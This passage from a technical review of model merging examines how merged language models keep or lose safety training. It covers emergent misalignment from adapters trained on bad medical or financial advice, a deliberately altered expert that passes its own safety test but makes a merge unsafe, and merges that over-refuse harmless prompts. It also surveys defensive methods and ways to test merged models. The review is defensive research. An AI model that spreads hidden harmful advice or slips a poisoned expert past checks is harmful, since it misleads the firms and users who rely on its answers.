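| Llama 3.1, 8B | 17% | below the base model, lowest 7% | rises to 54% |
| Mistral v0.3, 7B | 48% | 51–65%, nearly the same for both experts | 51–65%, nearly the same for both experts |

On Qwen and Llama, the harmful-response rate rose steadily with the uncensored expert's coefficient. Each merge contained only one task vector, so task arithmetic with a coefficient of 1 reproduces the expert. The highest rates are therefore roughly those of the uncensored experts, and smaller coefficients passed on only part of their behaviour.

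The four methods gave results within 3.5 percentage points of one another. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the task vector matters more than the method, which is probably right for a single expert. But TIES has no sign conflicts to resolve with only one task vector, so the test doesn't show whether the methods would give similar results when merging several experts.

The mathematics expert's apparent safety benefit is mostly a scoring error. Much of the improvement came from requests for copyrighted text, and it disappeared when the researchers checked whether the models had reproduced the text word for word. The mathematics expert seems to have had little effect on the safety of Qwen and Llama but to have made Mistral somewhat less safe. Mistral was the only base model tested that had weak safety training, so another feature of Mistral could be responsible.

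### Shared faults survive averaging

A firm that downloads several expert models may get more than one bad one. Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied this case in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, using published LoRA adapters that others had trained on bad medical or financial advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer also gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The medical and financial adapters had learned different kinds of bad advice, but both showed emergent misalignment.

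Zhou and Rodolà scaled each adapter's partner to the same size as the adapter, then mixed the two in varying proportions. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained. For two misaligned adapters, 100% would mean the merge was as misaligned as the weighted average of the two.

| Partner's share of the merge | Qwen2.5 14B, misaligned partner | Qwen2.5 14B, harmless partner | Llama 3.1 8B, misaligned partner | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless partner |
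|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 20% | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

An equal mix with a harmless partner keeps half of the misaligned adapter's weight changes but almost none of its broad misalignment. The partner does not need safety training to have this effect. When Zhou and Rodolà diluted the medical adapter for Qwen with a random one of the same size, only 38% of the broad misalignment remained. An equal mix of two misaligned adapters kept nearly all of it.

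Merging reduced the adapters' broad misalignment more than it reduced the bad advice they had learned directly. When a harmless partner made up 40% of the merge, the medical adapter for Qwen kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Zhou and Rodolà made 28 such comparisons, using four adapters and seven proportions. The bad advice survived significantly better in 22 of them, and the broad misalignment did so in none.

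This could easily mislead the firm if its medical expert model sometimes recommends dangerous doses and also gives alarming answers to everyday questions. After the merge, the everyday answers may look normal while some of the dangerous medical advice remains. The model would then pass a general safety test, so the firm has to test it on medical questions and have someone competent check the answers. Refusal is also only part of safety in medicine. Song and Zheng list factual accuracy and suitable expressions of uncertainty among the properties a medical merge must preserve, and regard this as an open problem.

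Zhou and Rodolà tested only LoRA adapters, and they scaled the partners to equal size, which allowed a cleaner comparison than an ordinary merge would. Without that scaling, a bad expert with a much larger task vector than its partners might keep more of its influence. Checking each expert before merging is not a complete safeguard. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that a deliberately altered expert can pass its own safety test and still make the merged model unsafe.

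### Does merging weaken safety training?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training before merging. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) measured this with 520 harmful instructions, using keywords to identify harmful responses. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-and-answer dataset, the harmful-response rate rose from 0% to 5.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and from 0.8% to 20.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A merged model that is less safe than its base model may therefore have inherited the problem from the fine-tuned models it combines. To isolate the effect of merging, researchers have to compare the merged model with those fine-tuned models as well as the base model.

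Zhe and colleagues found almost no loss of safety when they merged ordinary experts. They started from six safety-trained chat models, including the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They fine-tuned each on five harmless datasets, covering general instructions, mathematics and coding, and merged each model's five experts in all ten possible pairs. The merged models' average harmful-response rate on plain harmful requests was 0.0% for every base model.

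This is good evidence that merging does not automatically destroy safety training. It is less informative about small losses, because a model that gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts could still have a true rate as high as about 3%. The requests also seem to have been easier to refuse than those in Ma and colleagues' test, where Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 17% before any merging, so the rates in the two studies are not directly comparable.

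*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* suggests the opposite. It interpolated between pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions to improve calibration, and an appendix reports safety results for merges at every tenth of the way between the two. The tests were ToxiGen, which concerns hateful statements about minority groups (higher scores are safer), and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge (lower scores are safer).

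| Weight of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma 3 12B, ToxiGen | Gemma 3 12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5 7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5 7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

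Giving a tenth of the weight to the pretrained model lowered Gemma's ToxiGen score by 28.2 points, about two thirds of what it had gained from instruction tuning. Qwen lost its entire gain. Other abilities changed much less. With the same proportions, Gemma scored 76.2% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 77.1% for the instruction-tuned model.

Such a large drop from such a small change may not be entirely real. The evaluation software normally presents ToxiGen as yes-or-no questions about whether a statement is hateful. Gemma scored exactly 43.2 as a pretrained model and in the first three merges, which is what a model would score if it gave the same answer every time. If the yes-or-no format was used, the test measures whether a model recognises hateful statements and answers in the right form, not whether it would write them. The abrupt jump at the end could also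 come from a difference in prompting, such as using the chat format only for the instruction-tuned model. The sweep is a reason to test refusals after merging with a pretrained model, but it is poor evidence of how many would be lost.

### Is the base model a safety floor?

Based on these results, the paper nevertheless claims that no merged model is less safe than its pretrained base model, and that any merge between a base model and its instruction-tuned version is inherently at least as safe as the base model.

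Its own table contradicts the first claim. All nine Qwen merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below the pretrained model's 60.3. On WMDP, all nine Gemma merges and six of the nine Qwen merges scored worse than their pretrained models. The differences are small, and some may be due to chance, since the standard error on ToxiGen would be about 1.6 points if the test used the usual 940 statements. The results neither establish that the merges are more dangerous nor support a guarantee that they are safe.

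The arithmetic of merging doesn't prevent a merged model from giving harmful answers more often than both of its parents. A point halfway between two sets of weights can behave in a way that neither endpoint does. The same paper shows this for accuracy, with merged models that are more accurate than both parents.

The paper also argues that a merge adds no new risk because anyone can already download the pretrained model. This addresses the danger to the public from publishing weights, for which the pretrained model is a reasonable comparison, but it leaves out the difference in usefulness. The pretrained Gemma followed 19.4% of the instructions on IFEval, whereas the merge with nine tenths of the instruction-tuned weights followed 76.2%. A model that follows instructions well but has lost some of its refusals could be more useful to someone with bad intentions than the pretrained model.

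A firm deciding whether to deploy a merged model should compare it with the safest system it could realistically deploy instead, using the same prompts for both. Its alternatives are the instruction-tuned model or the separate experts, and it needs to know how much safety it gives up by replacing them. The pretrained model is usually the wrong comparison because the firm would not have put it in front of customers. On ToxiGen, the same Gemma merge is 15 points better than the pretrained model but 28.2 points worse than the instruction-tuned one.

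### Refusal overwrites the grading of harm

Merging can also weaken safety behaviour when both experts have had safety training. In July 2026, Choudhary and colleagues reported an experiment in which one kind of safety behaviour survived merging and another nearly disappeared. They fine-tuned two copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, using the same training settings for both. One copy was trained to grade how harmful a prompt was, using CARES, a collection of medical prompts with four levels of harmfulness. The other was trained on WildJailbreak to refuse harmful requests even when the wording disguised them.

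They merged the two experts in equal proportions using four methods. "Harm grading" in the table is accuracy on the four CARES levels. The other columns show how often each model refused jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and how often it answered harmless prompts.

| | Harm grading | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
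| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Harm-grading expert | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal expert | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models kept 92% to 97% of the refusal expert's score but at most 17% of the grading expert's. A developer who tested only jailbreaks would judge all four merges successful. The merged models also refused 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the base model, so some of their jailbreak resistance came with more over-refusal.

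Guessing among four equally common levels would score 25%, so even the best merge did worse than chance at grading. The models were probably refusing or answering in some other form instead of picking the wrong grade. The base model scored 0.3%, which suggests that much of what the grading expert learned was simply to respond with a grade. A merged model might still distinguish mild from severe harm internally but not show it in its answers. Either way, losing the grades would be a serious problem for a system that sorts patients' messages by risk.

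The grading expert also refused only 0.8% of jailbreaks, far fewer than the base model, though it may have responded to the rest with a grade rather than a harmful answer. An expert trained on safety data can therefore score very badly on a standard safety test, depending on which behaviour the training taught.

### Why the grading skill disappeared

The two task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so Choudhary and colleagues looked to their size for an explanation. In every layer, the refusal expert's weight changes were four to five times as large as the grading expert's, with lengths of 0.84 to 1.41 compared with 0.20 to 0.35. Averaging halves both vectors, so the refusal changes remain four to five times as large. TIES favours large changes more directly, and it kept the refusal expert's sign in 73.5% of the cases where the two experts' signs conflicted.

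SLERP gave nearly the same results as averaging, as it usually does on full weights. The merging software switches to ordinary interpolation when the cosine between two sets of weights exceeds 0.9995, and here the cosine was above 0.99987 in every layer.

The amount of training data probably contributed to the difference in size. WildJailbreak supplied almost 262,000 examples and CARES about 9,000, so the refusal expert received roughly 29 times as many updates. Choudhary and colleagues therefore trained a second refusal expert on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges.

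| | Harm grading, full data | Harm grading, equal data | Jailbreaks refused, full data | Jailbreaks refused, equal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal expert | 0.8% | 0.4% | 88.0% | 77.0% |
| Plain averaging | 12.7% | 10.5% | 81.1% | 58.8% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 10.5% | 81.2% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 0.4% | 82.2% | 69.2% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 20.0% | 85.3% | 29.2% |

Choudhary and colleagues read this as causal support for the explanation based on size, but the evidence is mixed. With three of the four methods, shrinking the refusal expert's changes did not restore the grading skill, and accuracy fell slightly. DARE with TIES recovered some of it, but its accuracy of 20.0% was still below chance. That merged model also refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks, about as many as the base model, so it had lost nearly everything the refusal training had added.

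The rerun also changed more than the task vector's size. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the new refusal expert was worse at refusing even before merging. They report that the share of weights that changed by more than 0.002 fell about 40-fold, but this does not show how much longer the refusal vector still was overall. Scaling the original vectors to the same length and merging them again would test the explanation more directly, but they leave this for future work.

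The experts' tasks may also conflict, whatever the size of their task vectors and even when the vectors are perpendicular. Both experts respond to harmful prompts, but one should grade the prompt and the other should refuse it, and a single answer cannot easily do both. The experiment did not include a model retrained on both datasets, which would have shown whether the two behaviours can coexist in a network this small. The problem attributed to merging may therefore come from a conflict that retraining would also have to resolve.

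Choudhary and colleagues also looked for the damage in the model's 104 attention heads by searching for the smallest set that each expert needed for its task. The grading expert needed 76 heads and the refusal expert 63, with 46 in common. Averaging preserved 82% of the heads that only the refusal expert needed and 43% of those that only the grading expert needed. Merging with DARE and TIES preserved 29% of the refusal heads and 60% of the grading heads, yet the merged model refused 85.3% of jailbreaks and could hardly grade harm. The share of heads preserved therefore does not predict which behaviour survives.

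The experiment covers one small model and one pair of experts, merged only in equal proportions. Giving the grading expert more weight might have produced a better balance, and a larger model might have more capacity for both behaviours. The experiment does show that a merged model can keep a high score on one safety test while its score on another collapses, so a firm should not rely on a single test. How often this happens with larger models is unknown.

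### What a safety-trained base model may explain

These studies disagree partly because they put the safety training in different places. Let θₚ be the weights of a pretrained model and s the change that safety training makes to them. If the experts all start from the safety-trained model, then θ₀ = θₚ + s, and task arithmetic gives

merged weights = θₚ + s + λ × (τ₁ + … + τₙ).

The safety change s stays in the merged model in full, whatever the coefficient. If the experts start from the pretrained model instead, and only one of them learns safety, its task vector is s and the result is

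merged weights = θₚ + λ × (s + τ₂ + … + τₙ).

The coefficient now reduces the safety training along with everything else. Plain averaging of five experts would keep only a fifth of s, as it would of any other expert's changes.

Zhe and colleagues started every expert from a safety-trained chat model, so the first formula applies and would lead us to expect the near-zero harmful-response rates they found. The sweep between pretrained and instruction-tuned models scaled down the instruction tuning, including any safety training, and its safety scores fell. The different starting points probably explain part of the disagreement, but this is an inference from separate studies that also used different models and tests. A direct comparison would train the same experts from a pretrained model and from its chat version, merge both sets with the same coefficients, and measure harmful responses and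 over-refusal in each.

Some evidence shows that starting from a safety-trained base model is not enough to keep a merged model safe. Mistral's harmful-response rate rose after Ma and colleagues added a harmless mathematics expert, so even an ordinary task vector may weaken safety training that was weak to begin with. The experts' training can also undo some of the change made by safety training. If each of ten experts reversed the same 5% of that change, averaging them would leave the loss at 5%, but adding their task vectors in full would raise it to 50%. Zhe and colleagues' result covers merges of two experts, so it is weak evidence that adding ten would be safe.

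A smaller coefficient does not always weaken safety behaviour in proportion. Choudhary and colleagues' refusal expert gained its resistance to jailbreaks from its own task vector. Averaging halved that vector, but the merged model kept 92% of the expert's score. The behaviour may have survived because the vector was large, or because the expert had learned to refuse by a wide enough margin.

Merging can make a fine-tuned model safer when it restores weights that have strong safety training. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a fine-tuned model with its original version reduces the safety loss from fine-tuning. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reports safer medical and financial models after adding weight changes from safety training. Both results fit the formulas,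 since these merges increase the share of s.

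## Methods for keeping a merged model safe, and how to test it

Merging a fine-tuned model with its original version restores some safety but loses part of the improvement from fine-tuning. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, measured both effects on an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K had raised its accuracy from 54.6% to 77.0% and its harmful-response rate from 14.2% to 22.1%. Merging the whole model with the original brought the harmful-response rate down to 17.7%, but accuracy fell to 65.7%. Newer methods try to change only the parts of a model that affect safety, and they differ mainly in how they find those parts.

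### Restoring the layers that drift

SafeMERGE repairs a model that a developer has fine-tuned with LoRA from an instruction-tuned base. The method also needs a safe adapter, which the developer trains on harmful requests paired with safe answers. It then goes through the adapted weight matrices one by one.

1. Subtract the pretrained model's weights from the instruction-tuned model's weights. The result, V, is the change that instruction tuning made.
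2. Let F be the change that the task adapter makes to the same matrix. Compute the cosine between F and CF, where C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖.
3. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace F with αF + (1 − α)S, where S is the safe adapter's change. Otherwise, keep F.

Multiplying by C removes the parts of F that lie in directions instruction tuning never used. If instruction tuning changed only the first of two directions, a task change of (1, 0) would have a cosine of 1, and a change of (1, 1) would have a cosine of 0.71. The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, so the second change would be borderline.

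The formula cannot detect an update that opposes the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues write that the method intervenes when an update becomes "sufficiently orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction". Reversing the sign of F also reverses CF, so the cosine between them stays the same. A task adapter that exactly undid instruction tuning would therefore get the same score as one that repeated it. V also contains everything else the model learned from instruction tuning, such as the chat format, so a low cosine does not necessarily mean a loss of safety.

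The method nevertheless worked well in its developers' tests. The table shows results for four models fine-tuned on GSM8K. The harmful-response rate is the share of answers to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, that Llama Guard classified as harmful. "Mixed training" means adding 2,500 safety examples to the fine-tuning data.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
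| Harmful responses, original model | 5.0% | 11.3% | 18.2% | 14.2% |
| Harmful responses, fine-tuned | 27.8% | 28.3% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Harmful responses, mixed training | 7.5% | 12.5% | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| Harmful responses, SafeMERGE | 7.5% | 8.8% | 8.2% | 10.1% |
| Mathematics, original model | 22.7% | 73.8% | 58.4% | 54.6% |
| Mathematics, fine-tuned | 27.4% | 78.2% | 70.1% | 77.0% |
| Mathematics, mixed training | 26.0% | 77.4% | 72.7% | 77.8% |
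| Mathematics, SafeMERGE | 27.0% | 78.5% | 72.9% | 78.4% |

SafeMERGE changed about half of the adapted matrices and gave the safe adapter a weight of only 0.2 to 0.3 in each. Replacing the weighted average with TIES made the results much worse on Qwen2.5, where the mathematics score fell to 56.7% and the share of harmful responses rose to 15.5%.

It is less clear whether choosing layers by cosine similarity explains the method's results. Djuhera and colleagues compared it with choosing layers by Euclidean distance, which lowered the mathematics score of Llama 3.1 to 42.1%, far below the original model's 73.8%. With a drop that large, something other than a poor choice of layers may have gone wrong. Comparing it with a random choice of the same number of layers would be more informative, because restoring as few as eight layers substantially reduced harmful responses.

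The researchers also chose most of their thresholds using the test prompts. In one check, they tuned the threshold for Llama 3.1 on a fifth of the data and got consistent results on the rest. For three of the four models, the SafeMERGE version gave fewer harmful answers than the original. The researchers did not test jailbreaks or over-refusal, so it is unclear whether these versions also refused more harmless requests.

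SafeMERGE repairs one model at a time. The firm could apply it to each expert before merging, but the merging coefficient would shrink the repair along with everything else in the task vector. Djuhera and colleagues also describe LSSF, a 2026 method that uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that matter for safety, which they consider more demanding than their own method.

### Keeping safety weights and task weights apart

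An earlier method handled the conflict between safety and over-refusal with a separate set of weight changes for each. In *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained two copies of a chat model on the same harmful questions and answers, one to make the harmful answers less probable and the other to make them more probable. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gave one "patch" that strengthens safety and another that reduces refusals.

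The two patches would largely conflict if both were added in full. Zhao and colleagues therefore dropped entries at random, as DARE does, but kept the weights that were most important to the safety patch and not to the other patch. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the jailbreak success rate on unfamiliar harmful requests fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. Refusals of harmless requests in XSTest also fell, from 8.0% to 3.3%, and the average score on general tests hardly changed. A rival method, SafeDecoding, cut jailbreak success to 1.5% but refused 80.8% of the same harmless requests.

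*LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar separation to merges of several experts. LED stands for the method's steps: location, election and disjoint merging.

1. Locate. Run examples of each task through the base model and that task's expert. Score every weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero.
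2. Elect. For each expert, keep the weights that score highly in both the expert and the base model.
3. Separate. Discard any weight that two or more experts have elected.
4. Merge. Multiply what remains of each task vector by a coefficient and add it to the base model.

In the toy model from earlier, suppose that expert A elects weights 1 and 3 and expert B elects weights 1 and 2. Both claim weight 1, so it stays at its base value. With a coefficient of 1, the merge adds (0, 0.3, 0.2, 0), whereas TIES added (0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0). The conflict is gone, but so is the largest change that A had learned. (As printed, the formula for the separation step removes nothing when there are only two experts. The step had a large effect on a merge of two, so this is probably a misprint.)

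The next table shows a merge of three 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models: an instruction-tuned model that supplies the safety training, a mathematics expert and a coding expert. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are sets of harmful requests, MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MBPP contains programming tasks.

| | Harmful responses, HarmBench | Harmful responses, SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP |
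|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 21.5% | 18.7% | 81.1% | 24.6% | 1.0% |
| Mathematics expert | 42.0% | 50.6% | 79.0% | 36.7% | not tested |
| Coding expert | 61.3% | 90.4% | not tested | not tested | 33.6% |
| Task arithmetic | 32.0% | 38.4% | 13.1% | 9.9% | 21.8% |
| TIES | 41.3% | 46.4% | 53.0% | 16.7% | 50.2% |
| Model Stock | 23.3% | 17.8% | 52.9% | 15.2% | 47.8% |
| LED-Merging | 20.8% | 10.4% | 52.4% | 15.1% | 44.6% |

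LED-Merging was the safest merge on both safety tests. But the abstract's claim that it preserves 95% of performance does not match the table, where its score of 52.4% is only 66% of the mathematics expert's 79.0%. The unmerged instruction-tuned model scored higher than the merge on both mathematics tests. Model Stock, which needs no examples or gradients, came close to LED-Merging on HarmBench and scored slightly higher on all three skills, so LED-Merging's advantage over it is mostly on SORRY-Bench.

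In an experiment with two Mistral models, separation reduced the merged model's rate of harmful answers to HarmBench requests from 63.0% to 16.0%. It also reduced the share of GSM8K problems the model solved from 72.9% to 50.3%. The instruction-tuned Mistral already scored 50.2% on GSM8K, so separation removed almost all the improvement that the mathematics expert had brought on that test.

The merged model had a low harmful-response rate even though both models in the merge had rates of at least 46%. The election step may have recovered safety behaviour that was present but weak. The merged model may also have become more reluctant to answer anything. Ma, Liu and colleagues did not test harmless requests, so they cannot rule this out.

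### Limiting movement in sensitive directions

Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, proposed AlignMerge, which leaves every weight free to change but makes some changes expensive. Let δ be the merged model's total change from an instruction-tuned base, and τₖ the task vector of expert k. The method looks for the δ that minimises

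Σ wₖ‖δ − τₖ‖²_G + λ‖Pδ‖²_F + μ × [max(0, A_min − A)]².

The first term keeps the merged model close to the experts. It weights distance by G, the Fisher information on ordinary tasks, so distance counts for more in directions that strongly affect the model's predictions. The next term penalises movement in the directions that most affect its predictions on safety examples. P picks out those directions, and F is the Fisher information on the safety examples. The last term adds a penalty only if the alignment score, A, drops below a floor, A_min.

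With only the first term, the best δ is the weighted average of the task vectors. G affects the result only when another term is smallest at a different δ. Suppose that in one safety-related direction the average change is a, G is 9, F is 4 and λ is 1. Minimising 9(δ − a)² + 4δ² gives δ = 9a/13, so the merge keeps 69% of the change in that direction. In directions that do not affect safety, it keeps the whole change.

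The penalty measures movement from the base model, so it discourages improvements in safety as much as losses. This makes sense if the base model is already very safe, but in Roy and colleagues' main test, on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the base model gave toxic answers 18.4% of the time. The rate was 6.1% for the safety anchor, a separate safety-trained model that they included in the merge.

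| | Toxic answers | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.4% | 73.5 |
| Safety anchor | 6.1% | 69.2 |
| Stronger of the two experts | 24.1% | 80.3 |
| Plain averaging | 22.7% | 78.4 |
| SafeMERGE, as reimplemented | 11.8% | 77.4 |
| Hammoud and colleagues' method | 10.5% | 78.0 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% | 79.6 |
| AlignMerge without the safety-direction penalty | 14.7% | 79.1 |
| AlignMerge without the alignment floor | 13.9% | 79.0 |

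On these figures, AlignMerge kept nearly all of the expert's reasoning skill and most of the safety anchor's advantage. Across four other model families, it reduced toxic answers to an average of 8.9%, compared with 23.4% for plain averaging.

The comparison with SafeMERGE is weaker than it looks because Roy and colleagues describe a different version of the method. Theirs compares the task adapter directly with the safe adapter and replaces whole layers, whereas the original compares the task adapter with the change made by instruction tuning and blends the layers. Low toxicity is also only one part of safety, since polite instructions for making a poison would not count as toxic. The alignment score measures how clearly the model separates safe and unsafe answers in its internal representations. AlignMerge optimises this score directly, so a high value is not independent evidence of success.

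Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly single-turn English prompts and merges with one or two experts, and that no other laboratory has replicated their results. They describe the method as protection against one kind of failure, not as proof that a merged model is safe.

### What the remedies cost

Each method's developers also ran the tests that support it. Competitors have rerun some methods as baselines, but they have less reason to tune them carefully than their own. The published rankings are therefore tentative, though each method's requirements are clearer.

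| | Models | Examples | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMERGE | Pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the base model, plus a safe adapter | 100 to 2,500 harmful requests with safe answers | One short training run, after which the merge runs on an ordinary processor |
| LED-Merging | Base model and a safety-trained expert | Questions with answers for safety and every other task | Gradients for the base model and every expert, plus a search for settings |
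| AlignMerge | Instruction-tuned base and a safety anchor | Safety examples and ordinary task examples | Gradients, a decomposition into directions, and optimisation |
| Safety patching | One chat model | Harmful questions with harmful answers | Two training runs, plus gradients |

SafeMERGE keeps more of merging's advantages over retraining than the other methods do. Training the safe adapter for ten passes over 1,000 examples of 200 tokens each means processing 2 million tokens. For the firm's 8-billion-parameter model, this takes about 10¹⁷ operations, or 1/500 of the retraining run in the earlier example. Training the adapter requires no task data, and the firm can reuse it for every expert with the same base model.

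LED-Merging is training-free, but it needs labelled examples for every expert, including any that the firm downloaded. AlignMerge needs safety examples that cover the failures the firm worries about, because it doesn't protect directions that matter only for other failures. No simple formula gives a merge that meets its alignment floor, so meeting it would normally take gradient steps, which would bring the method close to training. Safety patching requires training, and one of its intermediate models has learned to answer harmful requests, so the firm would have to store that model securely or delete it.

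A firm that can choose its experts can start more cheaply by fine-tuning them all from the same safety-trained model, merging them with a modest coefficient, and testing the result. If the merged model fails the test, a safe adapter is the easiest repair to try. The merged model needs testing whichever of these methods the firm uses.

### Testing the merged model as a new model

The firm should give the same prompts to the merged model, the base model and every expert, using the same chat format and sampling settings. Comparing their answers shows whether a fault is new or inherited, and which expert it probably came from.

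The harmful test requests should include plain ones, jailbreaks, and questions from each expert's field, where bad advice can remain after a merge that removes more general misbehaviour. The firm should record whether each response is harmful, a refusal or unusable. Unusable responses need their own category because they can make a broken model look safe. Ma, Liu and colleagues found that one Model Stock merge of Llama 2 experts could hardly follow instructions, so its harmful-response rate was not evidence of safety.

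The harmless requests should include both alarming-sounding ones, such as those in XSTest, and ordinary questions from the firm's customers. A merge can improve on one kind and get worse on the other, as the best existing merge on Llama 3 did in the comparison with data mixing.

If the model will sort messages by risk, the firm also has to test how well it grades harm, because Choudhary and colleagues' merged models still refused jailbreaks after almost losing that ability. The test should record the size and direction of each error. Calling a severe risk harmless is much worse than rating it one level too low, but plain accuracy counts each as one mistake.

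To test calibration, the firm can group answers by the model's stated or computed confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose the model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The first group is off by 20 percentage points and the second by none, so the average calibration error is 10 points. A merged model could be as accurate as its experts but have a much larger calibration error, and it would then express high confidence when it should send the customer to a person.

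Long answers should be tested separately. Djuhera and colleagues stopped each reply at 512 tokens, so they would have missed anything harmful that came later. The firm should allow as many tokens per reply as its product does, count replies that end repetitively or incoherently, and include conversations with several turns.

Finally, the firm should repeat the safety tests without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message). The model's good behaviour may depend partly or entirely on those instructions, which anyone with the weights can leave out. A model can also be unsafe with the instructions in place. One badly merged model in Ma, Liu and colleagues' examples repeated its safety instructions in full and then answered with an insult.

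### What zero harmful answers can establish

Suppose that the merged model gives no harmful answers in a test. If its true harmful-response rate is p, the probability of this happening with n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

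| Prompts with no harmful answer | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 520 | 0.58% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A perfect result on 520 prompts therefore supports the claim that the rate is below 0.6%, but only for prompts of the same kind. A test that uses plain requests in English doesn't show how the model handles jailbreaks or requests in Spanish. The result also gives little assurance against an attacker who keeps rewording a request until the model answers, because the attacker needs only one wording that works.

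The prompts may not be independent either. If the 520 prompts are 52 requests, each phrased ten ways, and the model responds the same way to every phrasing, the effective sample is 52 and the bound rises to about 6%. Sampling ten answers per prompt can reveal occasional failures, but the 5,200 answers don't count as 5,200 independent prompts.

Scoring errors weaken the bound further. If the classifier catches only 90% of harmful answers, the bound becomes 3/(0.9n), or 0.64% for 520 prompts. People should check a sample of the answers the classifier passed as well as those it flagged.

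Comparing the safety of two models requires more data than many developers expect. Suppose the base model gives harmful answers to 6 of 520 prompts and the merged model to 13. Four prompts draw harmful answers from both models, so two do so only from the base model and nine only from the merged one. If the models were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as nine to two would happen by chance about 6.5% of the time. The evidence that the merged model is less safe is therefore only suggestive, even though its harmful-response rate is more than double the base model's. The developer should test more prompts of this kind before treating the difference as noise.

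Choosing among many merges by their safety scores can make an unsafe model look safe. A model with a true harmful-response rate of 1% has a 37% chance of giving no harmful responses on a test of 100 prompts. If the firm tries 20 settings that all have this 1% rate, it should expect about seven to get perfect scores. It therefore needs one set of prompts for choosing the settings and a fresh set for the final test.

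### Why the experts' test results do not carry over

Testing the experts is useful for screening out bad ones, but it cannot certify the merged model. Suppose that for some harmful request, the base model scores refusing three points higher than answering. Coding training lowers this margin by two points, and so does medical training. Each expert still refuses, with a margin of one point. If the effects add up, a merge with coefficient λ has a margin of

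3 − λ × (2 + 2).

At λ = 1, the margin is −1, so the merged model answers a request that the base model and both experts refuse. Testing each expert separately would not have revealed the problem, because each one reduced the margin but left it above zero.

A merged model needs a new safety test whenever a coefficient changes. In the same formula, the margin is 0.2 at λ = 0.7 and −0.2 at λ = 0.8, so this small increase turns a refusal into an answer. Testing two values of λ does not show that the values between them are safe, because margins differ between requests and effects in a real network do not add up this neatly. When Ma, Liu and colleagues varied the share of weights they kept from each of their Mistral models, the harmful-response rate ranged from 7.75% to more than 25%.

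The same applies if the firm adds or removes an expert, switches merging methods, makes a new random draw for DARE, or compresses the weights, because each change produces an untested model.

Retesting takes little computation. Generating 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, 1/600 of the earlier retraining run, and the firm can reuse the results for the base model and the experts. Human review takes more effort. At one minute per answer, a person needs 167 hours to read all 10,000. A short automatic test can eliminate most candidates, so the firm can reserve the full test and human review for the exact weights it intends to deploy.

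## Merged models in public use, and the case of Rio 3.5

A company that merges its own expert models can trace a failed test to one of them and retrain that model. A developer who merges downloaded models can run the same tests but often knows little about how other people made those models.

### Merging one's own experts

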